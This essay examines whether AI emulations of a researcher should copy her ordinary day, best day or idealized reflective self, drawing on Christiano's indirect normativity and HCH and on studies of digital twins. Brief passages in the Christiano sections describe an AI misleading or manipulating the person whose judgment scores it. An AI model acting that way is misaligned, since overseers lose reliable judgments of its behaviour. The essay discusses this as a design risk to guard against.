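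The gains were also modest compared with the differences between people. Goldberg's psychologists ranged from 0.14 to 0.39 in accuracy, while replacing a psychologist with a model of that psychologist added only 0.03 on average. A model of an average psychologist was still less accurate than the best psychologist's ordinary judgments. Designers who want accurate answers might therefore gain more from choosing a more accurate person to copy than from correcting the errors of a less accurate one.

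Averaging can reduce error without imposing a linear formula. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, better than the typical model. A model fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency and the model still discarded insight. An emulation could similarly answer a question many times and average the results, but this would leave all of the person's biases in place, while averaging across 29 people cancels out some of their biases.

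### Who decides which answers were best

Goldberg could identify his most accurate psychologist because he had the patients' diagnoses. An alignment team that wants help with open problems has no correct answers to check against. If it picks the researcher's best answers by its own judgment, it will tend to pick the ones it already agrees with, and the copy will learn to agree with the team.

Goldberg looked for signs that would identify a good judge without knowing the diagnoses, and found no reliable ones. The predictability of a psychologist's ratings was unrelated to their accuracy. Agreement with the group was more informative. Models of the psychologists who agreed closely with the group average did about as well as that average, while models of those who agreed less did either much better or much worse. Goldberg compared different people, so the pattern may not hold across one person's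 days. If it does, a team that keeps only the days when its researcher agreed with her colleagues would lose both her worst ideas and her most original ones.

Choosing by state largely avoids this problem, because designers can set the conditions before they see any answers. They might require eight hours of sleep, no deadline that day and at least an hour for each proof. They can then test whether those conditions help by giving her proofs with planted flaws. If she catches more of them when rested, that is a reason to copy her rested state for proofs whose flaws nobody knows, provided the planted flaws resemble the real ones. Designers can't run this test on questions such as which research program to pursue, because they have no known right answer to compare hers with. For those questions, the choice of favorable conditions rests on general views about good judgment, such as Rawls's, and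 people can reasonably disagree about them, as do researchers who insist that they think best under a deadline.

### Doubt and exploration in a copy that is always fresh

An emulation that is always at its best might not behave like the person it copies. Some of her doubts come from mistakes she made when she was tired, and some of her ideas come from days when she was supposed to be doing something else.

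The worry about doubt applies more to a language model than to a brain emulation. Hanson's rested worker is a copy of a whole brain, so she still remembers her bad days and has whatever caution they taught her. A language model trained only on a researcher's best days has no such memories. If she learned to recheck her work because of mistakes she made when tired, the training data may include the rechecking without the mistakes that explain it, or may include less rechecking because she is confident on those days. This is another reason to train the model on all her days and then have it emulate her as she is when rested.

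Hanson's copies have to be restarted often to stay at their peak, because peak performance depends partly on being brief. A copy restarted from this morning's state remembers nothing learned since. The previous copy can leave it notes, as people do for their colleagues, but a half-formed suspicion about a proof is hard to put in a note. Long projects may need one copy to keep going, and that copy will tire as people do.

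Exploration is harder to preserve. Klehe and Anderson count the direction of effort, meaning whether people attend to the task at all, as part of motivation, and maximum conditions leave people much less choice about where to direct their effort. That helps when someone has already picked the right task, but a researcher under evaluation is less likely to stray from hers and notice that her colleagues are working on the wrong problem. A copy of her in that state would be a good assistant but might be poor at finding new directions.

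Removing random error also makes extra copies less useful. Suppose five independent copies of the reviewer each look for one of the unfamiliar flaws, which she catches 40% of the time. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Five copies that always give her most common verdict will all miss it. The real chance for the varying copies is probably lower than 92%, since copies of one person share her blind spots, but any variation gives them some chance.

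The best policy therefore depends on how the answers will be used. If a team needs a single estimate that it can't check, such as how long a repair will take, it should remove the reviewer's scatter. Some scatter is worth keeping when one good answer among many bad ones is enough and people can recognize it. Finding flaws in proofs is often like this, because once a copy points to the faulty step, others can check it. The copies can be well rested in both cases. If the reviewer catches an unfamiliar flaw 60% of the time on her best days, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of five independent copies of her in that state would find it.

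## The case for copying what the person would conclude after long reflection

The main argument for the idealized target starts from problems that nobody solves in a day. Five rested copies of the proof reviewer are useful only if she could find the flaw in a day's work. If she has no chance of answering a question q correctly in any state she has ever been in, her typical-day chance, Σ f(s) · P(correct | q, s), is zero. Keeping only her best states changes the weights, but the sum is still zero, and so is the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds. To get a correct answer, designers have to put the copy in a state that she never reached.

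If a rested copy has even one chance in a million of finding the answer in a day, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million independent copies finds it. Someone then has to pick that answer out of a million, which is much harder when the answer is a plan to control a superintelligence than when it is a faulty step in a proof.

People also solve hard problems over years of ordinary days. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, and a copy could work the same way, carrying its notes and memories from one day to the next. But a state includes the time available, so once the copy has spent longer on a problem than the original ever did, it is in a state the original was never in, even though each of its days might look ordinary.

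The argument therefore supports giving the copy more time, but not necessarily giving it every relevant fact or removing the person's biases. Philosophers have defended those larger changes, mostly to explain what is good for a person.

### Four accounts of an idealized self

On idealized-preference accounts, what is good for someone depends on what she would want under better conditions. Joe Carlsmith gives several reasons for idealizing in *On the limits of idealized values*. In one example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but he would stop caring in this way if he knew it was a robot without consciousness. In another, Denny wants a grand piano even though he knows the money could save several lives, but he would donate the money if he imagined those lives more vividly. An account based on current wishes would have to accept what both men want now. Idealization allows people to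 be wrong about what to value while still basing the answer on their own attitudes.

Henry Sidgwick considered an early version of this idea in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. On this version, a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. His foresight and imagination improve, but his dispositions to desire must stay as they are now, because conduct can change what people want. Sidgwick did not think that a man who had come to enjoy "the life of a contented pig" was living well just because he was satisfied. He found this conception too elaborate to be what people ordinarily mean by a person's good, and went on to define that good through desires in harmony with reason.

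In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at appropriate times, and the desires that survive count as rational. If a man hoards money because he grew up poor, the urge might fade as he reminds himself that he is no longer poor. Brandt allowed only information available in the person's own time, and he ruled out rewards, punishments and the influence of anyone's prestige. The process leaves the rest of the person's psychology unchanged, including any desires that persist after he has repeatedly considered the facts.

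Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, separates the idealized person from the actual one. He imagines a traveler, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated, and that milk would be hard on his stomach while clear fluids would help. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with full knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, and with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place, and answers that it would be clear fluids. Lonnie's actual condition, including his illness, stays fixed.

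Michael Smith's adviser, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is fully rational. She has no false beliefs and every relevant true one, and she deliberates correctly. For Smith, correct deliberation includes revising her desires until they are coherent, so she may gain some and lose others. The adviser considers what the actual person should do given that person's real circumstances and failings.

| Account | What changes | What stays fixed | Role of the idealized self |
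|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick's version | Foresight and imagination | Present dispositions to desire | Example |
| Brandt | Repeated, vivid awareness of available facts | The rest of the person's psychology | Example |
| Railton | Full information and unlimited powers of thought | The actual person's condition | Adviser |
| Smith | True beliefs, correct deliberation, coherent desires | The actual person's circumstances and failings | Adviser |

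*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) mentions philosophers, such as Lin, who argue that an account of welfare can do without idealization. If they are right, a designer would have one less reason to copy a researcher's idealized wishes, but the researcher might still need the extra time to solve a hard problem.

### Example and advice

Smith's paper *Internal Reasons* (1995) shows that following an idealized self's example can be a mistake. Smith borrows a case from the philosopher Gary Watson, in which a squash player has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk over and shake hands. But he isn't calm, and if he walks over he may well hit his opponent. His rational self would therefore advise him to keep away.

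An emulation can use the idealized person as an example or as an adviser. She is an example in the formula for the idealized target, P(y | q, s*). To make her an adviser, designers keep her in state s* but change the question to "What should the actual person, in state s, do about q?" If the actual person is a tired reviewer, the adviser has to know about her fatigue, her deadline and the colleagues who will act on her answer.

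The change makes no difference when the question is whether a proof is valid, because the correct verdict is the same whoever receives it, but it makes a large difference when the answer is an action. Suppose an alignment team has ten oversight methods that look equally promising, and only one works. After long reflection, the idealized researcher knows which one it is, so she deploys it without a trial. An emulation trained to act as she would might learn to skip the trial without learning which method works, in which case it would choose correctly one time in ten.

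A perfect copy of the idealized researcher would avoid this mistake, since it could name the right method. But any copy built in the near future would know less than the idealized person. She already has all the facts, so she has no reason to gather evidence or ask a colleague for a second opinion. An adviser who knows the copy's limits would tell it to do both. This seems a strong reason to prefer advice over behavior as the target wherever the copy will choose actions as well as give verdicts.

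### Christiano's 2012 formalization

None of these philosophers was trying to build the idealized person. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend idealized-preference theories as a promising approach to the goals of a very powerful machine. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and enforce, literally and forever, whatever moral principles people give it, throughout the universe. If people tell it to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each endlessly repeating one very pleasant experience. More than two thousand years of moral philosophy have not produced a consensus, so they doubt that another fifty would produce principles safe to hand over.

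This is a good reason not to give anyone's current moral theory to a machine with that much power, but a weaker reason to idealize the values of an emulated researcher whose colleagues can reject what she suggests.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a precise way to define a goal through an idealized person. Indirect normativity, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means telling an AI how to find out what is valuable instead of telling it directly. Christiano did not think his formalization solved the problem of controlling AI, but he knew of no earlier precise goal that an AI could pursue without caveats and without obviously terrible consequences.

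His first step is to specify a person. Designers record what she perceives and how she responds, then define her as the simplest model that fits the recording. The recording can be ordinary, like the one used for a typical-day copy. But the model has to do more than summarize it, because the next step puts her in a situation very different from anything recorded.

That situation is a hypothetical environment designed for thinking, with an enormously powerful computer she can use to test ideas or to run other minds that help her. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the proposal, describes her as spending centuries reflecting on the nature of the good.

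The last step is to read out her conclusion as a utility, meaning a measure of how good an outcome is. *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be after an idealized process of reflection

The AI then chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, E[U(w) | do(a)]. In the 2012 version, the process returns a single number, which the AI tries to maximize. The number can still depend on what the AI does, because the person can use her computer to work out how the AI behaved and then score that behavior. The AI might therefore influence her by behaving in ways that would mislead someone who simulated it. She would need to protect her reasoning before she examined the AI closely.

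The AI would act on its best estimate of what the person would conclude after centuries of reflection, without having to run that reflection, and could improve the estimate as it learned more. The essay on value-loading compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which specifies an exact number that would be very hard to calculate.

The choice between ordinary and best days comes up again in designing the person's environment. The essay's author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which suggests leaving hunger out of the model. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of the basis for people's empathy. One compromise would be to let the person feel hunger but not make decisions while hungry. The essay's author considers every such engineering choice an ethical one too, and thinks the conclusions could depend heavily on it.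 That seems right, because a small difference at the start could grow over centuries of thought.

Christiano later had doubts about the hypothetical setting too. An AI capable enough to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and people in such strange conditions might reach bad conclusions. He has since proposed asking what real people conclude after they have had time to deliberate under an AI's protection. At short intervals, each person would look at how they had changed and estimate how much of what they valued had been lost as a result. The AI's score would be the remaining shares multiplied together, then multiplied by a final judgment of what the AI had achieved.

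Because the shares multiply, even tiny losses become large over time. A loss of 0.001% an hour leaves about 42% of the original value after ten years. Christiano himself saw many problems with combining the numbers this way. But the method gives the AI a reason not to manipulate people into conclusions that would be easy to satisfy, provided someone can detect the manipulation as it happens.

### HCH: long reflection from short episodes

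Another of Christiano's schemes needs nobody to think for centuries, or even for a week. In *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagines a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as she would. The person whom the machine imitates has the same machine, so a copy of her can consult another copy, who can consult another. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". He called it his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", but a problematic one. As an equation,

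HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

where H(q, HCH) is the person's answer to question q when she can put further questions to HCH.

The proof reviewer could check a proof far too long for her to read by asking ten copies to check one chapter each. Each copy asks ten more to check parts of its chapter, and so on until the pieces are small enough to check directly. The copies then pass their findings back up, and she combines them. If each copy works for one hour, each added level multiplies the total hours of work by about ten.

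| Levels below the first copy | Copies, and hours of work | Equivalent for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Less than two working days |
| 3 | 1,111 | About 28 forty-hour weeks |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | More than 500 working years |

All the copies in the last row can be rested. Each is in a state that the reviewer can reach, except that she has never had such a machine. HCH is therefore a way to build long reflection out of best-day copies. She can also use the variation among copies by asking several of them the same question and comparing their answers.

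The scheme is also easier to turn into a training method. Christiano defines a version of it for a particular prediction algorithm P. The person consults a machine, which answers with P's predictions of what she would say with the machine's help. Designers can give a real person the current predictor, record what she answers with its help, and train the predictor on her answers. They cannot train an AI directly on the scores that a complete HCH would give its actions, because nobody can supply those scores. Christiano thought that an AI guided by those scores would be much more likely to act well than the version he knew how to train.

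The questions must get simpler as they pass from one copy to the next. If the reviewer answers every question by asking the machine the same question and repeating its reply, any answer satisfies the equation. For example, either "the proof is valid" or "the proof is invalid" would be consistent at every level. The equation determines the answer only if every line of questioning eventually reaches a copy who can answer without help.

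Critics doubt that HCH reproduces long reflection at all, and one compared it to an infinite bureaucracy. Some problems divide easily. If the question is which house to buy, one copy can look up the schools in a neighborhood, another can look up the prices, and a copy above them can weigh the two. But a mathematician who spends ten years on a problem may come to see it in a way she could not have explained in the first year. In HCH each copy works only for a short session, so a copy that needs an unfamiliar theory has only that session to learn it.

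Its defenders don't need the equivalence to be exact, because for safety work it may be enough if a large team of copies can do what an expert could do, even if the team works differently. Some human institutions already work this way, though their members can spend years learning a subject. Experiments on predicting people's slower judgments provide some evidence about how much a machine can recover from short episodes, but they don't test a tree of a million copies.

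Christiano was also unsure how capable HCH would be in practice. The trainable version cannot be more capable than the predictor it uses, and he thought it might be less capable. He also saw a tension between capability and faithfulness. If each copy of the reviewer accepts only claims she can check herself, the final answer is more likely to reflect her judgment, but she will reject good ideas that she can't follow. Accepting such ideas more freely may allow the system to solve harder problems, but a persuasive mistake can then reach the final answer.

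### Idealizing competence and idealizing values

A proof is valid or invalid whatever the reviewer thinks of it. If she spends a free month on a flawed proof and ends up convinced that it is sound, the month has made her judgment worse, and a colleague who finds the flaw can show this. Designers can therefore use planted flaws to test different ways of idealizing her competence, such as giving her more time or teaching her particular facts first. Her reflection is a means of finding out whether the proof is valid, so if a theorem-proving program does better than any version of her, they can use the program instead.

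Her values may have no independent standard to be checked against. The team might ask her how much risk to people alive today is acceptable for the sake of people in the distant future. On an account like Smith's, the right answer is whatever fully rational reflection would lead to, so nobody can compare her conclusion with an independently correct one. If her idealized self reaches a conclusion that horrifies her today, either she is mistaken now or the reflection corrupted her.

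The second possibility is hard to rule out by definition. *New MetaEthical.ai Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines a brain's rational utility function as the one it would reach by making better decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". A commenter asked how anyone could measure the distortion. To measure it, a designer would already need to know the person's undistorted values, which the definition was supposed to identify.

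In *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, Tiberius holds that correct judgments about what we have most reason to do result from a process we can follow, and that this process depends on practical wisdom. She acknowledges that a full defense of her view would need a comprehensive account of wisdom, which nobody has yet, so she offers a method for defending such an account instead. A team that wanted to emulate someone's wiser self would still have to choose an account of wisdom, and its choice would affect what the emulation valued.

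Other writers think that questions of value have answers independent of what anyone concludes. *By Which It May Be Judged* argues that defining fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair would be circular, like defining a number as whatever anyone thinks is a number. If so, even a very well-informed person could reflect for centuries and still be wrong about fairness, as she could be about a proof. Idealized values would then be more like idealized competence in principle, but this wouldn't help designers much in practice, because they have no agreed way to plant a moral error and see whether the person catches it.

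Much of alignment researchers' work combines factual estimates with value judgments. To decide whether a model is safe to release, they need to estimate how likely it is to cause serious harm and decide what likelihood would be acceptable. Two researchers might both put the chance at 2% and still disagree about whether to release it. A team could give a copy much more time to estimate the chance, and let the people who will live with the result decide how much risk is acceptable.

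Some questions are hard to classify as matters of competence or of values. *Indirect decision theory* argues that people can leave even the theory of rational choice to an AI, including the question of what "expected utility given action a" should mean. The copy needs only competence to answer that question if it has a single correct answer. Otherwise, part of the answer may express what the person cares about, and a team that treated the question as technical would be delegating a decision about values without noticing.

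Reflection meant only to improve competence can also change values. Alfred loses his concern for the robot puppy by learning a fact about it, and Brandt's procedure depends on facts having this effect. A copy that studies AI systems for a century might change its mind about which of them can suffer, and then about what people may do to them. Its estimates of risk could improve over the same years, so the team couldn't keep the better estimates and discard the new values by stopping the copy earlier. The team could ask for evidence that people can check, such as a proof or a prediction, and decline to act on conclusions that rest only on what the copy has come to value.

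## Which version language models produce now

Most language models that imitate individuals today don't reproduce the person's typical day, best day, or idealized reflective self. Their answers tend to be better informed than the person's ordinary answers and more like other people's. Being better informed can make them look like copies of the person's best day, but most of the extra competence comes from the underlying model and has little to do with how the person thinks when rested.

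### Digital twins and their originals

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins, which are language-model imitations of particular people, in 19 studies on subjects including hiring algorithms, political donations and luxury goods. The 1,784 participants had each already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers put all of a person's earlier answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1, which answered the new questions as that person. They compared its answers with the person's own on 164 outcomes.

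They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the question's scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins that do too.

| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
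|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over a model that knew nothing about the person, but they did help rank people. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. The full twins are in the right order, but each is still off by one point.

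A correlation of about 0.20 is low, partly because people are hard to predict from questionnaires. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on other participants' answers to the same new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with answers from 650 people.

They then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation.** Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average their answers were 0.175 of the scale away from those of a model that knew nothing about the person, and 0.252 away from the person's own.
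- **Stereotyping.** The full twins' answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of twins built from demographics alone.
- **Representation bias.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their originals did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins knew more than their originals and reasoned more as textbooks recommend.

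Hyper-rationality is most relevant to which version of a person a twin copies. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge where people did not. They also did not show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third option changes people's preference between the first two. The twins exceeded each person's limits even though the prompts included evidence of those limits in the person's answers to 85 questions testing cognitive abilities.

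Some of the twins' apparent lapses were not human lapses either. People tend to stick with the default option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably read about the famous result. So when a twin of the proof reviewer makes a well-known mistake, it may be repeating what psychologists have written about people in general.

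The paper suggests treating twins as well-informed advisers instead of as copies. This role resembles that of Railton's Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge, but a twin is a general model adjusted slightly toward a person, rather than that person with more information. Its recommendations are therefore weak evidence of what that person would recommend if they knew more.

### What an accuracy of 85% means

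A better-known result seems to contradict this. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave a language model each transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. The headline figure was 85%, but this is a ratio:

normalized accuracy = (agent's accuracy in predicting the person's answers) / (person's accuracy in repeating those answers two weeks later)

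If someone repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and the agent matches 68% of all her answers, the ratio is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85, though the agent still got nearly a third wrong. Dividing by her own consistency is reasonable, since nobody can expect a copy to predict answers she would not repeat, but it makes the result sound closer to a perfect copy than it is.

The ratio can also exceed 1. In the earlier example of a single proof, a model that always caught the flaw matched the reviewer's verdict 70% of the time, while she matched her own verdict only 58% of the time. The model's ratio would be 0.70/0.58, or about 1.21. A copy can therefore score high without reproducing any of her variation, including her bad days.

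Much of the score comes from knowing what kind of person she is. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, in a later version of the work the interview-based agents score 0.83 on the survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added, while agents that know only demographics score 0.74. The score is 0.66 in economic games, where people make choices instead of reporting opinions.

Park's group also reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but they calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting which statements most people agree with. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, which removes this advantage.

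The choice of questions probably matters too. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions from the same survey. Their best correlation across people was 0.59, although their best accuracy, 78.8%, was only slightly above the 74.8% in the Funhouse Mirrors study. Filling a gap in a survey is presumably easier than predicting someone's behavior in an experiment she has never seen.

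Averages can also hide which people a twin copies badly. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models read the Facebook posts of 125 users and complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, better than the 0.68 from drawing scores at random from a large reference population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Two smaller models had a slightly lower average error than GPT-4, 0.47, without seeing any posts.

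These models are old, and three of the four are small, so the size of the errors may differ in current ones. The pattern should still concern anyone copying a researcher, because teams choose which researchers to copy for their unusual qualities, and a twin that drifts toward typical answers will lose those qualities.

### Asking a model to be less able

The twins in these studies were not told to be fallible. Designers might hope to get a person's ordinary or tired self by asking for it. Several groups have tested whether models can imitate people less able than they are.

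Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six language models reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils answered about 69% of questions correctly, while the models scored between 96% and 99%. The more capable models were generally further from the pupils. Random guessing scored 38%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

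*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) looked for particular mistakes using cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, long and wide? Many people say 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. The researchers gave two four-question tests to 473 adults and to simulated people whose prompts described their personality, their enjoyment of thinking and how reflective they were.

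All the models described themselves believably, and their answers to questionnaires about personality and enjoyment of thinking closely followed the profiles. But every persona that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played, even those with the lowest level of reflection, got every reflection question right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave one tempting wrong answer in 2,400.

Other models did make human-like mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer on one test 33.3% of the time, which matches the human rate after adjusting for people who had seen the questions before. But only the averages matched. Half of its personas made no mistakes on that test, and only 20% got two or three of the four questions right, compared with 73% of people. In a smaller comparison, Claude Fable 5 came closest to people's overall rate, giving the tempting answer 36.2% of the time across both tests.

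The personas were also too consistent. People's scores on the two tests correlated at 0.36, but in the three models that varied, the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.97. A person who falls for one trick question often sees through the next, whereas a character that these models portray as unreflective seems to be unreflective on every question. A tired copy of the proof reviewer would therefore miss every kind of flaw more often, while the real reviewer, when tired, might miss sign errors but still notice a bad definition.

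Models imitate people's limits more closely when designers specify those limits in detail. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4's programming errors resembled students' errors only after researchers told it which errors were common and how often they occurred. Balog and Bakken restricted how many facts from a text the model could keep before it answered, to imitate a child's limited working memory, and this brought its scores significantly closer to the pupils'. Both methods depend on knowing which limits to impose, so emulating a particular researcher this way would require a record of her mistakes.

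These experiments all varied how able or reflective a person is in general, whereas tiredness is a temporary state. The nearest evidence comes from *TutorUp* (2025), a system in which new tutors practice on simulated students who have lost interest in the lesson. The simulated students mostly followed their assigned level of engagement, but two tutors noted that the students were "too smart". Inattention affected how the students talked more than how well they thought. Similarly, a prompt that describes the reviewer as exhausted may produce a copy that complains of exhaustion but still finds the flaw.

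### Where the extra competence comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason and give good answers. The argument that maximum likelihood training aims at people's ordinary behavior applies only to the first stage, because the second rewards answers for being correct or helpful, whether or not a person would have given them.

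*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. A transcript might show someone deciding, word by word, whether "seaplane" or "bunkpunk" is an English word. The researchers checked how much probability each model gave to what the person did next.

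Across three families of open models, the further training nearly always made the models worse at predicting people. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. These effects are small, but in successive generations of the Qwen models, the gap between the base model and the instruction-trained version grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even as the base models' predictions improved. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

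Overconfidence cannot be the only reason assistants predict people less well than base models. Binz and colleagues found that the assistants' best guesses were also worse, and overconfidence alone would not change those. Suppose the reviewer catches a certain flaw 70% of the time. A model that predicts 70% has an average log score of −0.61 and a model that predicts 95% scores −0.93, but both name her most likely verdict, so both guess correctly 70% of the time. The further training must therefore also have changed which answers the models expected.

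In the same study, telling a model about the participant, including age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers, made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The Funhouse Mirrors study also found weak gains from personal data, and here the result held for base models too. Removing the assistant training would therefore make a copy more human, but not necessarily more like the person being copied.

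Further training can also make models more humanlike. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier collection of experiments, predicted people's behavior on new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did. But the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built from Centaur did worse than twins built from GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur is based on an older and weaker model.

The way a model picks its answers can add competence as well. Designers control this with a setting called temperature, T. If a model gives answer y the probability p(y), it will produce that answer with probability

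p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(z)^(1/T), summed over every possible answer z

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor its most likely answer, and near zero it gives almost nothing else. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models to imitate chess games between weak players. At low temperature, a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500.

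The explanation resembles the reason Goldberg's models outperformed the clinicians they copied. Weak players make different mistakes in the same position, so their most common move is often better than what any one of them would reliably find. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not show the same improvement, so the effect depends on the data. A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), distinguished this canceling of errors from two other ways a model can surpass its sources: relying on whichever expert is strongest on each question, and combining what different experts know.

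An emulation trained only on the reviewer's verdicts could average out her random errors and keep her habits. But a general model has learned from millions of people, so its most likely answer also leaves out the habits that set her apart. Similarly, the chess model plays better than the players it learned from, but its moves wouldn't be recognizable as any particular player's best game.

Published writing also makes a copy look better because it leaves out mistakes the writer caught. Suppose a researcher writes 100 drafts, 40 of them with a serious mistake, and abandons 30 of those after noticing the mistake. She publishes the other 70, of which 10, or 14%, are mistaken. A model trained only on the papers may learn their confident tone without learning the checking that justified it. Editors and colleagues also improved some of the papers, so the model partly copies their work as well as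 hers.

DigiDan copies the published self of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser made it by training GPT-3 further on his books and articles, as they describe in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and took four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Readers then tried to find Dennett's answer among the five. Experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but well short of the 80% that the researchers had expected.

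The result is impressive for a model that is now several generations old, but the test only compared considered writing with other considered writing. Dennett wrote his answers knowing that experts would read them. The test gives little evidence of how he argued in casual conversation, or whether he would have accepted the model's answers on reflection.

Sounding like someone is also easier than thinking like them. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on imitating individuals' posts, messages and dialogue, and found them better at reproducing vocabulary and opinions than at recalling what the person had said before. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) tested models on simulating scholars, which is closer to the case of an alignment researcher. The models did better when they had the scholar's own research history than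 when they had a random author's. Three senior doctoral students judged whether the output showed the scholar's way of thinking or only imitated earlier papers, and they agreed with one another only moderately. If trained readers find the difference hard to see, a team could easily mistake a good imitation of its researcher's writing for her judgment.

### What the controls change

Designers can adjust a finished model in several ways, but these adjustments may not let them choose between a person's ordinary day, best day and reflective self.

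A **state prompt** tells the model what condition the person is in. In most of the experiments above, it moved the output toward a stereotype of that condition. Telling the model that it may be wrong can help it produce errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no reflection errors until Weatherhead and colleagues told it that plausible wrong answers counted as playing the role correctly. It then gave the tempting answer 10.2% of the time. This shows that the model can act out a mistake on request, but not that it makes the mistakes a given person would make.

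Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most common answer more often, whether or not that answer is right. The table shows the effect on a perfect model of the reviewer when familiar and unfamiliar flaws are equally common.

| Temperature | Familiar flaws caught | Unfamiliar flaws caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 40% | 65.5% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 31% | 65% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

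At a temperature of 0.5, the copy's overall rate is almost the same as hers, but it no longer makes the different kinds of mistakes in the same proportions as she does. None of these settings makes it resemble her best day, when she would catch more flaws of both kinds. Low temperature slightly raised the digital twins' average correlation, from 0.197 to 0.232, as one would expect if it removed noise. Raising the temperature can't restore errors that a model gives almost no probability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no reflection errors at any setting from 0 to 1.

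**Choosing the best of several samples** moves the output toward the standard of whoever does the choosing. This is harmless when the standard is a valid proof, but much less so when the copy is giving an opinion. Suppose a faithful copy of the researcher endorses a safety plan in 20% of samples because she has serious doubts about it. If her colleagues favor the plan and keep the most convincing of ten independent samples, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten endorses it. Choosing that endorsement would misrepresent her, even though she might have said it, because she usually would not endorse the plan.

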